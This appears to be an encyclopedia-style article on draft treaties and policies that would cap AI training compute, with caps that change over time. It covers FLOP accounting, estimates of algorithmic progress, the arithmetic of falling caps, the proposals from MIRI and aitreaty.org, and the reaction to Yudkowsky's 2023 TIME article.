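# Draft AI treaties and policy proposals with limits on training compute that change over time

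## What a limit on training compute is, and who proposed limits that change

Developers train modern AI models on specialised chips, which process enormous amounts of text and other data and gradually adjust the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions. The computing power this takes is usually called compute. Since 2023, a few advocacy groups and researchers have drafted treaties and policies that would limit how much compute anyone may use to train a single model, mainly because they fear that people could lose control of sufficiently capable AI. Several of the drafts also provide for the limit to change over time.

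Six organisations recur in this debate. Conjecture, a London company founded in 2022, researches how to keep AI systems controllable. ControlAI is a campaign group that lobbies lawmakers; its head, Andrea Miotti, previously worked at Conjecture. PauseAI is a protest movement that Joep Meindertsma started in the Netherlands in 2023. The Existential Risk Observatory, a small Dutch nonprofit led by Otto Barten, tries to bring risks of human extinction into public debate. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, California, has worked since the 2000s on the dangers of superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially exceeds human ability at all or nearly all cognitive tasks. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published the open letter of March 2023 that asked laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Within the industry,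 OpenAI, the maker of GPT-4, had written a month earlier that the most advanced developers might at some point need to agree to limit the growth of compute.

### Counting the operations

Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Construction Physics' *How Much Computing Power is in a Data Center?* describes a FLOP as an addition, subtraction, multiplication or division on floating-point numbers, which are a computer's way of writing fractions and decimals. (FLOPS, with a final S, usually means operations per second, a measure of a machine's speed.) Multiplying the number of chips by the speed each one sustains and the length of the run gives the training compute. For example, ten thousand chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second for sixty days perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

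People disagree more about where to start and stop counting. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks training runs, counts only the final run, not the experiments before it. By that measure, OpenAI's GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5, although Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably used more once the experiments are included. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, an Existential Risk Observatory review of treaty proposals, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) also report disagreement over whether a legal count should include post-training (the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow the main run) and the compute used to run the finished model.

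OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave that model's training compute as about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. The company has since stopped publishing such figures, so those for later GPT models are outside estimates. Construction Physics puts GPT-4, from 2023, at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly seventy times as much as GPT-3. The New York Times estimated nearly 10^27 FLOP for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026. Internazionale published that estimate in translation in *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia* (2026). It is about double the roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP used for Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, which Epoch AI still listed in September 2026 as the largest known training run. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, gives a higher figure of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for a 2026 frontier model, "probably Mythos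 5" from Anthropic, but this is one outsider's guess.

Estimates of a model's training compute can differ by about a factor of two. For GPT-2, released in 2019, Construction Physics gives 2.3 × 10^21 FLOP and Internazionale gives 5 × 10^21. This difference matters little when comparing proposals whose limits are ten or a hundred times apart, but it would matter a good deal to a company accused of exceeding a limit.

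Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six. At that rate, a developer would go from a tenth of a limit to the limit in less than a year and a half. If the estimates for OpenAI's models are right, their training compute grew more slowly, about threefold a year from GPT-4 to Astra.

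### Why compute and not something else

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) gives two reasons to govern AI through compute. AI systems become more capable as developers train them with more compute, a pattern researchers call scaling laws. Compute also comes from hardware, which officials can identify, count and track.

On the practical side, Scholefield and colleagues quote Sastry and colleagues' description of compute as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable." It is detectable because a large run needs a very large installation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Astra as the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs (the chips that do most AI training), according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. That many chips are hard to hide. Compute is excludable because chips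 are physical goods, so one user's use of them prevents another's, and because governments can step in at a few bottlenecks in the supply chain. It is quantifiable because speed multiplied by time gives the total compute used. Sastry and colleagues point out that the other inputs to AI, especially human skill, are much harder to measure, and they compare compute with uranium.

The alternatives to training compute look worse. Scholefield and colleagues write that the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) rises with training compute but is harder to monitor, that the amount and quality of training data have no standard measure, and that model architecture is hard to put into numbers. Regulators care most about what a model can do, but the UK's AI Security Institute has acknowledged that present tests cannot certify a system as safe, and PauseAI, which includes expected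 capabilities in its own threshold, concedes that they are hard to predict. A developer can also plan a run's compute before it starts, when a rule can still prevent the run, whereas nobody can test a model until it exists.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) calls training compute a useful proxy for capability, citing the link between compute and benchmark scores. Sceptics reply that scaling laws are observed patterns with no deeper law behind them, and individual models do stray from the pattern. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives the example of Grok 4, which reviewers did not judge markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Some suspect that xAI lacked improvements in method that its rivals had.

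If that suspicion is right, Grok 4 shows that algorithmic progress can keep a ranking of models by training compute from matching their ranking by ability. Algorithmic progress means better methods that let a model reach the same ability with less compute. In MIRI's treaty draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) expect models trained at a given scale to be more capable, "potentially much more", by the time any agreement takes effect. A limit fixed at the same number of FLOP therefore allows more capable models every year, and this is the main reason the number has to change.

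A training limit also doesn't restrict models that already exist. Sastry and colleagues note that once a developer publishes a model's weights (the file of trained values), individuals can download them and run the model on their own machines.

### Caps and reporting thresholds

A compute cap is a legal ban on training runs above a stated amount of compute. A reporting threshold is an amount above which a developer may still train a model but must report or meet other duties. News coverage tends to call both "compute thresholds", which obscures the difference.

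The compute thresholds that governments have written into law trigger reporting duties. The EU's AI Act classes general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as posing "systemic risk". Their developers must assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents, but may still train larger models. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, until President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. A California bill, SB 1047, would initially have covered models above 10^26 FLOP too, but the governor vetoed it.

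MIRI's draft, by Scher and colleagues, would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would face no restrictions. The ban would start at a tenth of the level at which the EU begins to impose extra duties. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, would exceed the limit, since Scher and colleagues estimate that its training used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

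Treaty proposals generally set lower thresholds than the laws do. Scholefield and colleagues list 10^21 FLOP from Miotti and Akash Wasil, 10^23 from Tolga Bilge's draft treaty, 10^24 from Robert Trager and others, and 10^25 from PauseAI. Regulation begins at these thresholds, and in some of the proposals it means oversight rather than a ban. The table compares the estimated compute of training runs with the thresholds.

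| Model | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Highest line the run crosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2.3–5 × 10^21 | 10^21 (Miotti and Wasil) |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3 × 10^23 | 10^23 (Bilge) |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 10^25 (EU AI Act, PauseAI) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2025 | 4 × 10^24 | 10^24 (Trager and others, MIRI's ban) |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 10^26 (revoked US order) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | nearly 10^27 | 10^26 (revoked US order) |

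A ban at 10^24 would stop anyone from training another model with as much compute as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, which Internazionale puts at 2.6 × 10^24. With 2026 methods, the same compute would produce a far better model than it did in 2022, which is roughly why MIRI set the limit so low.

Over time, there is pressure to raise reporting thresholds and lower caps. A reporting threshold is meant to pick out the few models worth an official's attention, but the number of models above any fixed threshold keeps growing. In *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?*, Epoch AI identified xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025, as the first model it estimated above 10^26 FLOP. It projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030, with a 2030 range of 61 to 528 between its conservative and aggressive scenarios. These projections count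 only notable, publicly known models. Even the low end leaves regulators with the choice Epoch AI describes, between handling a large number of models and raising the threshold. A cap is meant to keep everyone below a dangerous level of ability. Algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed to reach that level, so a cap has to come down to remain effective.

The existing laws leave the adjustment to officials. The EU Act assigns it to the AI Office, and the Biden order assigned it to the Secretary of Commerce. In a 2024 paper that Scholefield and colleagues cite, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler wanted revisions as often as every couple of months.

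### Four designs

The treaty drafts go about it in four ways, and a single draft can combine several of them.

A falling cap lowers the permitted amount of training compute over time to offset algorithmic progress. Under Miotti and Wasil's 2023 draft treaty, member states would meet at least once a year to review the limit.

A tiered cap sets two or more levels of training compute, each with stricter rules than the one below. In the best-known versions, private developers may train up to a certain level, and only a single international laboratory may exceed it. Bilge's treaty adds a higher level, 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, that even the laboratory may not exceed.

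A cap can rise either on a timetable or after developers have shown that models at the current level are safe. Supporters of a rising cap want development to continue at a pace that testing can match, so they have to accept larger models eventually. Supporters of a falling cap are trying to delay those models.

A conditional pause is a halt that begins or ends when a named body finds that stated conditions hold. The Existential Risk Observatory's version allows development above a compute threshold under strict audits, but gives an international network of AI safety institutes the authority to stop it if the risks become unacceptable. MIRI's version begins by halting development towards superintelligence until it can proceed safely, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades.

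## How a moving limit works, and what it does not count

Whether a cap tightens or loosens over time depends on how fast the treaty changes the permitted compute and how fast developers learn to do more with the same compute. Researchers combine the two in "effective compute", which is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. Anson Ho explains the measure in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 Epoch AI newsletter post. If a new method reaches the old level of ability with a third of the compute, a developer who uses as much compute as before gets a model that would previously have taken three times as much.

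### The arithmetic of a cap

Let C(t) be the cap in year t, in FLOP, and A(t) the efficiency of the methods available that year, with A = 1 in the base year. The largest legal run then has an effective compute of

E(t) = C(t) × A(t)

If efficiency grows by a factor g each year and the treaty multiplies the cap by r each year, this becomes

E(t) = C(0) × (r × g)^t

so effective compute at the cap grows by r × g a year. Under a fixed cap, r is 1 and effective compute still grows by g, which is why a limit that never changes in law loosens in practice. To hold effective compute level, the treaty has to set r = 1/g. If methods get three times better in a year, the cap has to fall to a third. A rising cap that doubles every year (r = 2) while methods improve threefold (g = 3) lets effective compute grow sixfold a year. With no cap at all, and compute growing about fivefold a year as Epoch AI estimates,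 the same g gives fifteenfold. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) has a lower figure for uncapped growth, about tenfold a year, which its authors call conservative.

The falling cap is the most sensitive to g, because an error in g compounds every year. Suppose a treaty starts at 10^24 FLOP, where MIRI's draft puts its ban, and divides the cap each year by g, the factor by which methods improve. After four years the cap is 10^24 divided by g^4. The table shows the result for four values of g, all of which researchers have proposed. The last column assumes one chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second. These figures illustrate the formula and do not appear in any treaty draft.

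| Yearly gain in efficiency (g) | Time for effective compute to grow tenfold under a fixed cap | Falling cap after four years (FLOP) | Time one chip needs for a run of that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25 months | 1.2 × 10^22 | about a year |
| 6 | 15 months | 7.7 × 10^20 | 22 days |
| 10 | 12 months | 10^20 | 3 days |
| 60 | 7 months | 7.7 × 10^16 | 3 minutes |

At g = 3, the cap in the fourth year still permits a training run a few times the size of GPT-2's. At g = 6, it would forbid a run the size of GPT-2's. At g = 60, it would forbid anything that takes a single chip more than three minutes. No inspectorate could enforce that, and it would ban a lot of work that nobody considers dangerous.

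*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) reaches the same conclusion without the table. Peter Barnett, who also co-wrote MIRI's treaty draft, points out that a training threshold works only while dangerous models need large, monitored clusters of chips. As methods improve, the threshold has to fall, and so does the size of the cluster needed for a dangerous model. If a single consumer graphics card were ever enough, he thinks governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible. He puts the rate of improvement between 3× and 60× a year, which covers nearly the whole table.

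If a treaty body misjudges g, its cap will allow much more or much less effective compute than intended. If it cuts the cap to a third each year but methods improve tenfold, effective compute at the cap grows by about 120 times in four years. If it cuts the cap to a tenth each year but methods improve only threefold, effective compute at the cap falls to less than a hundredth of its starting level over the same period. More frequent revisions reduce the growth between reviews. With g = 6, effective compute at the cap grows sixfold between annual reviews, but by only about 35% between reviews held every two months.

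### How fast methods improve

The figure of three comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which used data on some 230 models from 2012 to 2023. All of them had scores for how well they predicted the next word in standard collections of text, two taken from Wikipedia and one called the Penn Treebank. The paper started from a scaling law that predicts a model's error from its number of parameters and the amount of its training data. It then let each parameter and each word of data count for more each year, and looked for the yearly increase that best fitted the scores. After comparing around ninety versions of the formula, it found that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), a little under a threefold reduction each year.

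The estimate covers only pre-training, the main training run. It leaves out fine-tuning, prompting techniques and everything else that improves a model afterwards. The data stop in 2023, before the first models trained to reason at length, so the estimate is best read as a record of past progress. In the February 2026 post, Ho, the study's joint first author, criticizes the method for treating every laboratory as having equally good software at any given moment, which is untrue. He also cites Parker Whitfill's argument that correcting this could make the growth rate up to nine times slower. With updated data, the study's 95% interval runs from 1.5× to 64× a year.

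Epoch AI's next attempt, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), dealt with a different weakness. No single benchmark, or set of test questions, can track a long trend, because models go from failing a new one to scoring nearly perfectly within a year or two. The paper combined many benchmarks into one ability score per model, much like a chess rating. It then used two steps to separate the improvement due to compute from the improvement due to methods.

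They first estimated how much extra compute raises ability when nothing else changes. They took three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained by one recipe at several sizes, and plotted the ability score against the natural logarithm of training compute. The average slope, k, was 0.168. They then took the best models of each period, subtracted the gain that this slope would predict from their compute, and attributed the remainder to better methods. The remainder grew by about 0.297 units a year. At that slope, reaching the same ability takes about one-sixth as much compute each year as the year before (e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 5.9).

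Nearly everything depends on k, which is estimated from twelve models. The first Llama family gives 5× a year, the second 4×, and Llama 3.1 gives 20×, for reasons the researchers could not explain. They combine the families' intervals into a range of 1× to 50×.

The same study can be used to estimate how a cap would affect ability, which rises with the logarithm of effective compute and so grows much more slowly. Frontier models improved by about 0.55 units of ability a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. If training compute had stood still, better methods alone would have added about 0.3 units a year, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5. At the central estimate, a fixed cap would slow the frontier to a little over half its recent pace, and a jump like the one from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 would take 22 months instead of 12. A cap that doubled every year would add only about 0.12 units a year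 to the 0.3 from better methods, bringing progress to about three quarters of the recent pace.

The highest estimates are for a different rate. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, the first author of MIRI's treaty draft, measures how quickly later developers match an ability that somebody has already reached. He combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, for about 80 models released between 2023 and 2025. For each level on the index, he fitted a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them. The median slope across levels was 16× a year. An average weighted by his own judgement of which levels had the best data was 57×, which he rounds to 60×.

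Scher checked the result against two of Alibaba's Qwen models. The later model came out seven and a half months after the earlier one, took about a tenth of the compute to train and did better on tests, which is consistent with a rate of around 40× a year. After allowing for other studies, he estimates an overall rate of 20× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

On LessWrong, where the full text of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* appeared, one commenter objected that the result came mostly from Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used large amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Scher reran the analysis without those models and got 44× for the average and still 16× for the median, and the commenter withdrew that objection. The commenter's other objection still stood, that slopes for single levels ranged from 2× to 30,000×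 a year, too widely for the method to pin down a rate. The commenter also noted that developers increasingly tune models to benchmarks, which makes later models look more efficient than they are.

Scher and the commenter then wrote down forecasts, and they disagreed much more about the method than about the coming year. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, from September 2025, took an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Scher predicted that by 29 September 2026 somebody would match its index score with about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, and the commenter predicted about 3 × 10^23. Under either forecast, the compute needed for that level of ability would fall from above the threshold of MIRI's proposed ban to well below it, into the range where the draft requires only approval and monitoring.

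If a treaty aims to keep a known dangerous ability out of reach, the relevant g is the catch-up rate, which measures how soon a smaller run will reproduce that ability. But part of the measured catch-up happened because developers could learn from stronger models, and a worldwide cap would stop anyone from building new ones. The fast rates would probably persist while developers below the cap caught up with existing models, and then slow. This is only a guess about direction, because no one has measured progress under a worldwide cap.

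Several estimates from 2026 are towards the low end or middle of the range. In February, Ho's best guess was about 10× a year including post-training, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×, though he adds that his answer might vary from day to day. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2× to 6×, based on a 2024 study. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), from October, cites an estimate that the price of running openly published models at a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science falls 3.22× a year (90% interval 1.54× to 6.75×), after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. Before that correction, the price declines range from 9× to 900× a year. The corrected figure is close to the pre-training estimate, which is mildly reassuring, although the price of using a model is not the same as the compute needed to train it.

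*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), which studies models without reasoning training, shows how both low and high estimates of efficiency gains can be right. Over the whole sample period, compute at the frontier grew nearly 5,000-fold, while improvements shared across the industry raised efficiency only 7.5-fold. Yet the compute needed to reach modest levels of ability fell by a factor of up to 8,000. On this evidence, better methods mostly reduced the compute needed for ordinary ability and did much less to advance the best models.

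The same paper reports that developers differ by up to 61 times in the compute they need to reach a given ability. A single A(t) for the whole world does not capture this difference. At g = 3, a factor of 61 equals nearly four years of progress, so a cap tuned to the average company would be several years out of date for the most efficient one. A cautious treaty body would have to track the most efficient developer, whose methods outsiders know least about.

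### Whether efficiency depends on compute

The formula treats C and A as separate, so A keeps growing even if the cap is lowered. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives some reason to doubt this. It reports experiments in which researchers trained old and new kinds of model at a range of sizes. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, beat the older LSTM design by more as the runs grew. In Ho's account of the results, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Much of the progress that earlier studies credited to a steady flow of new ideas may therefore have come from applying a couple of ideas at ever larger scale.

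If that is right, efficiency belongs in the formula as A(t, C), and a cap both limits C and slows the growth of A. The values of g in the table would then be too high for a capped world, because researchers measured all of them while compute was growing four- or fivefold a year. A falling cap set by those values would fall faster than necessary. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) states the same condition for its own model, in which ability depends on the simple product of efficiency and compute only if algorithmic progress is equally large at every scale. The paper suggests testing this with estimates made at several scales.

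Ho finds the argument only suggestive. The experiments used between 10^13 and 10^18 FLOP, and the researchers extrapolated across five orders of magnitude to estimate a rate of 2.23× a year at 10^23 FLOP, the scale of real models. They also did not test improvements in training data, which he suspects produced most of the recent gains. Companies have moved from raw web text to heavily filtered and often machine-written material, and they spend billions of dollars on it. In the year before he wrote, models kept improving without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does. If data is the main driver, a cap on compute would not slow most of the progress unless a treaty also restricted research, as MIRI's draft would.

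### What a training count leaves out

Even if g were exactly right, the treaty's limit would still be a count of operations, and the same count can produce very different models. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* lists the kinds of compute that a simple total accounts for poorly, beginning with post-training.

After the main training run, developers now put models through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training reinforces whatever led to correct answers. This reasoning training often adds more ability per operation than other kinds of post-training. Epoch AI roughly calculates that early reasoning models gained as much on some science and mathematics benchmarks as they would have from ten times the training compute. A limit on the main run alone leaves out these gains, and adding post-training to the same total would count all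 operations equally even though some add more ability than others. MIRI's draft therefore gives post-training a separate limit.

GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI attributed this to OpenAI's focus on scaling post-training on a smaller model. A cap between the two would have banned GPT-4.5 and permitted GPT-5, even though GPT-5 is better by about a year of frontier progress on Epoch AI's scale.

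How much this matters depends on whether it lasts. Laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic said in early 2025 that they could keep expanding reinforcement learning at that rate for only one or two years before reaching the limits of their computing infrastructure, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to return to the usual pattern of using more compute than its predecessor. The New York Times's estimate for GPT-6 Astra is about double the largest run known before it, which suggests that it did. GPT-5 may turn out to have been a brief exception, but its compute count was lower than that of a worse model.

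Distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, also distorts the count. A large model produces answers, explanations or whole textbooks of synthetic data, and a smaller model learns from them. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the ability of the model it learned from and took about 3% of the compute. The usual count covers only the small model's run and leaves out the operations that went into the large model, without which the small one could not have existed.

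Distillation lets a developer reach an existing level of ability with less compute, but Ho notes that if the largest model anyone has trained took 10^25 FLOP, distilling it doesn't give access to abilities beyond that model's. Distillation therefore weakens a cap meant to prevent the spread of existing abilities more than it weakens one meant to prevent new ones. Researchers disagree about whether estimates of g should include distillation. Epoch AI's 2025 study excluded distilled models to isolate the effect of the final run. Scher included them, reasoning that developers will use existing models to train new ones whether or not analysts leave them out. Scher's choice seems more useful for setting a cap, even though it doesn't isolate the effect of the final run.

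Finally, a limit on training compute does not count improvements made after training. Many recent models give better answers when they compute for longer, so the ability users get depends partly on how much they spend on each question. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites a 2023 estimate by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson that developers can cut the compute needed to run a model by about a factor of ten if they use ten to a hundred times more to train it. The reverse is presumably also possible, at least over some range, so a model trained just under a cap could perform like a larger one for anyone willing to pay for more compute per question. Epoch AI adds that coding environments, web search and other tools make a finished model more capable without using any training compute.

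Barnett takes running time seriously but thinks his proposed regime may already cover part of the problem. If reaching a dangerous level through longer computation takes a great deal of hardware, only large clusters could do it, and the regime would already monitor those. Scher is less reassured, at least about high-stakes tasks. He argues that having a model do a single task usually costs little compared with the budgets of people who might misuse it, so whether the model can do the task at all matters more than the cost.

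### Compute as a first filter

Critics have used these gaps to argue against compute thresholds in general. Sara Hooker's 2024 paper, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, rests on the objection that scaling laws are only observed patterns. According to Scholefield and colleagues' summary, critics who make this objection conclude that compute is a limited proxy for risk and call for thresholds that combine several measures.

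In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler accept that compute is an imperfect proxy and propose a more limited use for it. They think a threshold should serve as an "initial filter" that picks out models that might be dangerous, so that officials can examine those more closely with better tools. The Institute for Law & AI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* similarly defends thresholds as a trigger for duties such as reporting and evaluation.

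The reply works well for reporting thresholds, because a filter can be crude if a closer review follows. If an official had flagged Grok 4 for its size and found it no more capable than smaller rivals, the result would have been some extra paperwork. GPT-5 is a harder case, since a more capable model can fall below the threshold. But a threshold set well below the frontier would still have caught it, and the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP appears to be low enough.

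The argument supports a cap much less, because a cap prevents the closer look. Nobody would train a model above MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP, so nobody would find out whether it was harmless. Scholefield and colleagues report a point from the researcher Luca Righetti that adds to this problem. He argues that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous, since answering questions about biology is far from helping a novice make a weapon. Tests are therefore better at showing that a model is safe than that it is dangerous, but under a ban on training there is no model to test.

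Scher and colleagues defend their ban on other grounds. They write that nobody knows what scale of training would produce a dangerous model, and that they prefer a conservative limit because setting it too high could be catastrophic. This argument holds even if compute tracks ability only loosely, as long as the cap is low enough to err toward banning safe models rather than allowing dangerous ones. It does require a wide margin, which shrinks by a factor of g every year the cap stays fixed. Their draft keeps a filter only for the monitored runs below the ban.

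## Limits that fall as algorithms improve

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a decision theorist at MIRI, had warned about superintelligence for two decades. In TIME magazine in March 2023, he called on governments to cap the computing power anyone could use to train an AI system, and to move the cap "downward over the coming years to compensate for more efficient training algorithms". He had declined to sign the Future of Life Institute's recent letter asking for a six-month pause. The news site Futurism quoted him as saying the letter was "understating the seriousness of the situation" and asked for too little.

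His case for going that far depends on how long safety research might take. More than sixty years passed between the first ideas about AI and the abilities of 2023, and Yudkowsky thought that learning to make superhuman AI safe could easily take half as long. Engineers usually learn to make things safe by failing and trying again, but he expected a failure with a superhuman system to kill everyone. He also doubted that anyone could calculate in advance which systems would be dangerous, so a laboratory might cross a critical line "without noticing". If he is right, a halt would need to start well before the danger is visible and last for decades. A limit on compute would suit such a halt because officials can apply it without knowing what a model will be able to do.

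He therefore wanted a worldwide, indefinite moratorium on large new training runs, with no exceptions for governments or their armed forces. Governments would shut down the large GPU clusters, track every GPU sold, and quickly make agreements to stop the work from moving abroad. The one exemption he considered was for AI trained solely on problems in biology and biotechnology, without text from the internet, and he would have dropped it if it complicated matters at all.

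Yudkowsky did not specify a starting limit, how fast it should fall, or who would decide either, but his thirty-year figure allows a rough test. If the ceiling had started at 10^24 FLOP and algorithms improved threefold a year, it would have to fall to about 5 × 10^9 FLOP to offset this, which a phone can perform in a fraction of a second. At 1.5× a year, the low end of the updated interval that Ho reports, it would have to fall to about 5 × 10^18 FLOP, less than four hours' work for one AI chip. Progress would probably slow if nobody could train large models, but even slow progress adds up over three decades. A falling ceiling might delay progress for some years by itself, but for a thirty-year delay, governments would also have to control chips, as Yudkowsky proposed, or research.

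His remarks on enforcement drew most of the attention. He wrote that if intelligence showed a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster, governments should be "willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He added that they should fear a war between nations less than a breach of the moratorium, and that allied nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to reduce the risk of large training runs.

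Airstrikes need targets that spies can find, and as a compute ceiling falls, the chip clusters that could break it get smaller and harder to find. A sixty-day training run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 480 chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second. If governments set the ceiling at 10^24 FLOP and cut it to a third every year, then after four years six of those chips, few enough to fit in a cupboard, could break it in sixty days. By then the threat of bombing would matter much less than the register of GPUs, which Yudkowsky mentioned in only four words.

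### The reaction to the TIME article

Within days, Fox News correspondent Peter Doocy raised the article at the White House. He cited Yudkowsky's prediction that "literally everyone on Earth will die" and asked the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, whether she would agree that this "does not sound good" (Fox News, *White House responds to concerns about AI development*). She laughed, complimented his delivery, and said several times that the administration had a "comprehensive process". She also pointed to its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, published the previous October, which sets out five principles on matters such as data privacy and algorithmic discrimination. None of them limits the size of the models anyone may train. The Independent's report, *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks if AI development means* (Asher, 2023), opened with her laughter. Neither headline mentioned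 the compute ceiling, and Doocy's questions, as Fox News reported them, were about extinction and whether AI could become self-aware.

Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* mentioned the ceiling but wrongly described it as a limit on "the power draw" of a computer that trains AI, which would limit electricity, and left out the plan to lower it. It also claimed that Yudkowsky wanted to threaten nuclear strikes on countries that kept researching AI. The article did raise a serious objection, which was that the countries most likely to build a forbidden cluster are the United States and China, and either would treat an airstrike on its soil as an act of war. Vice argued that nuclear weapons exist and the risk of their use had been growing, whereas superintelligence was hypothetical and the AI of 2023 had no mind of its own.

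Mike Solana, who writes the newsletter Pirate Wires, was also hostile. His *Bomb the Data Centers (Smart People Agree)* treated the article as a suggestion that "we start bombing data centers". Futurism was friendlier, quoting the passage about the falling ceiling and concluding that a man who had spent his life on the subject might be "worth a listen".

Yudkowsky replied to critics on Twitter that he had not proposed using nuclear weapons. He had proposed destroying a data centre that might kill everyone, even if the country building it had nuclear weapons and threatened to retaliate, so in his view the risk of a nuclear exchange came from the other side. He thought the allies should announce this policy well in advance, because unclear commitments had helped start both world wars. He also argued that every law ultimately rests on force, and that people who back a law should admit it.

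He conceded that most treaties bind only the states that sign them, and that it is "extraordinary" for an alliance to announce it will strike a non-signatory. His precedent was Israel's 1981 airstrike on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor. In a forum discussion, a commenter added Israel's 2007 strike on a suspected nuclear site in Syria and noted that neither attack led to war. Another replied that both were easy cases because a nuclear power had attacked a country without nuclear weapons. The precedents therefore don't help much with China, which has nuclear weapons.

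Others in the discussion disagreed about how unusual the proposal was. Some argued that countries outside the Biological Weapons Convention would also eventually face force if they flagrantly ignored it, though diplomacy and sanctions would come first. Others objected that penalizing a treaty's members is different from attacking countries that never joined. One commenter thought the plan's merits depended on the probability of catastrophe. At 99%, which he took to be Yudkowsky's view, running a greater risk of nuclear war could be rational, but below 20%, which he thought was the view of most AI experts, the plan was "absolutely insane". Hardly anyone in these exchanges asked how fast the ceiling should fall or who should change it.

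### The aitreaty.org letter

In October 2023 a group of forecasters and researchers proposed a milder version to governments in an open letter at aitreaty.org. They published it just before the first global summit on AI safety, which the British government hosted on 1 and 2 November. Tolga Bilge, a British forecaster then studying for a master's degree in mathematics at the University of Bergen, led the group. It also included Eli Lifland, a co-founder of the forecasting group Samotsvety; Molly Hickman of the Forecasting Research Institute; Siméon Campos of the risk-management organisation SaferAI; and Jonathan Mann, a cybersecurity architect.

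The letter called for an international treaty with four parts. The first was a set of global thresholds on the compute used to train any one model, "with a procedure to lower these over time to account for algorithmic improvements". The second was a joint safety laboratory modelled on CERN, the European particle physics centre. The third was access to safe models through APIs, which let outside software use a model while it stays on its owner's servers, in the hope that countries with access to useful AI would feel less need to race for their own. The fourth was a commission to check that states complied.

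The team's press release, *Top AI and Policy Experts Call for an International AI Safety Treaty* (2023), compared this commission with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. It called for a working group at the summit to draw up a blueprint. It also shortened the list to three parts, dropping the APIs. It described the compute thresholds as limits but didn't mention lowering them, so someone who read only the press release would have taken the proposal for a fixed cap.

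The first commenter on a forum post of the letter was also unsure what "threshold" meant, and asked whether it was a maximum that nobody could exceed or something else. The only reply was "That is my interpretation, yes."

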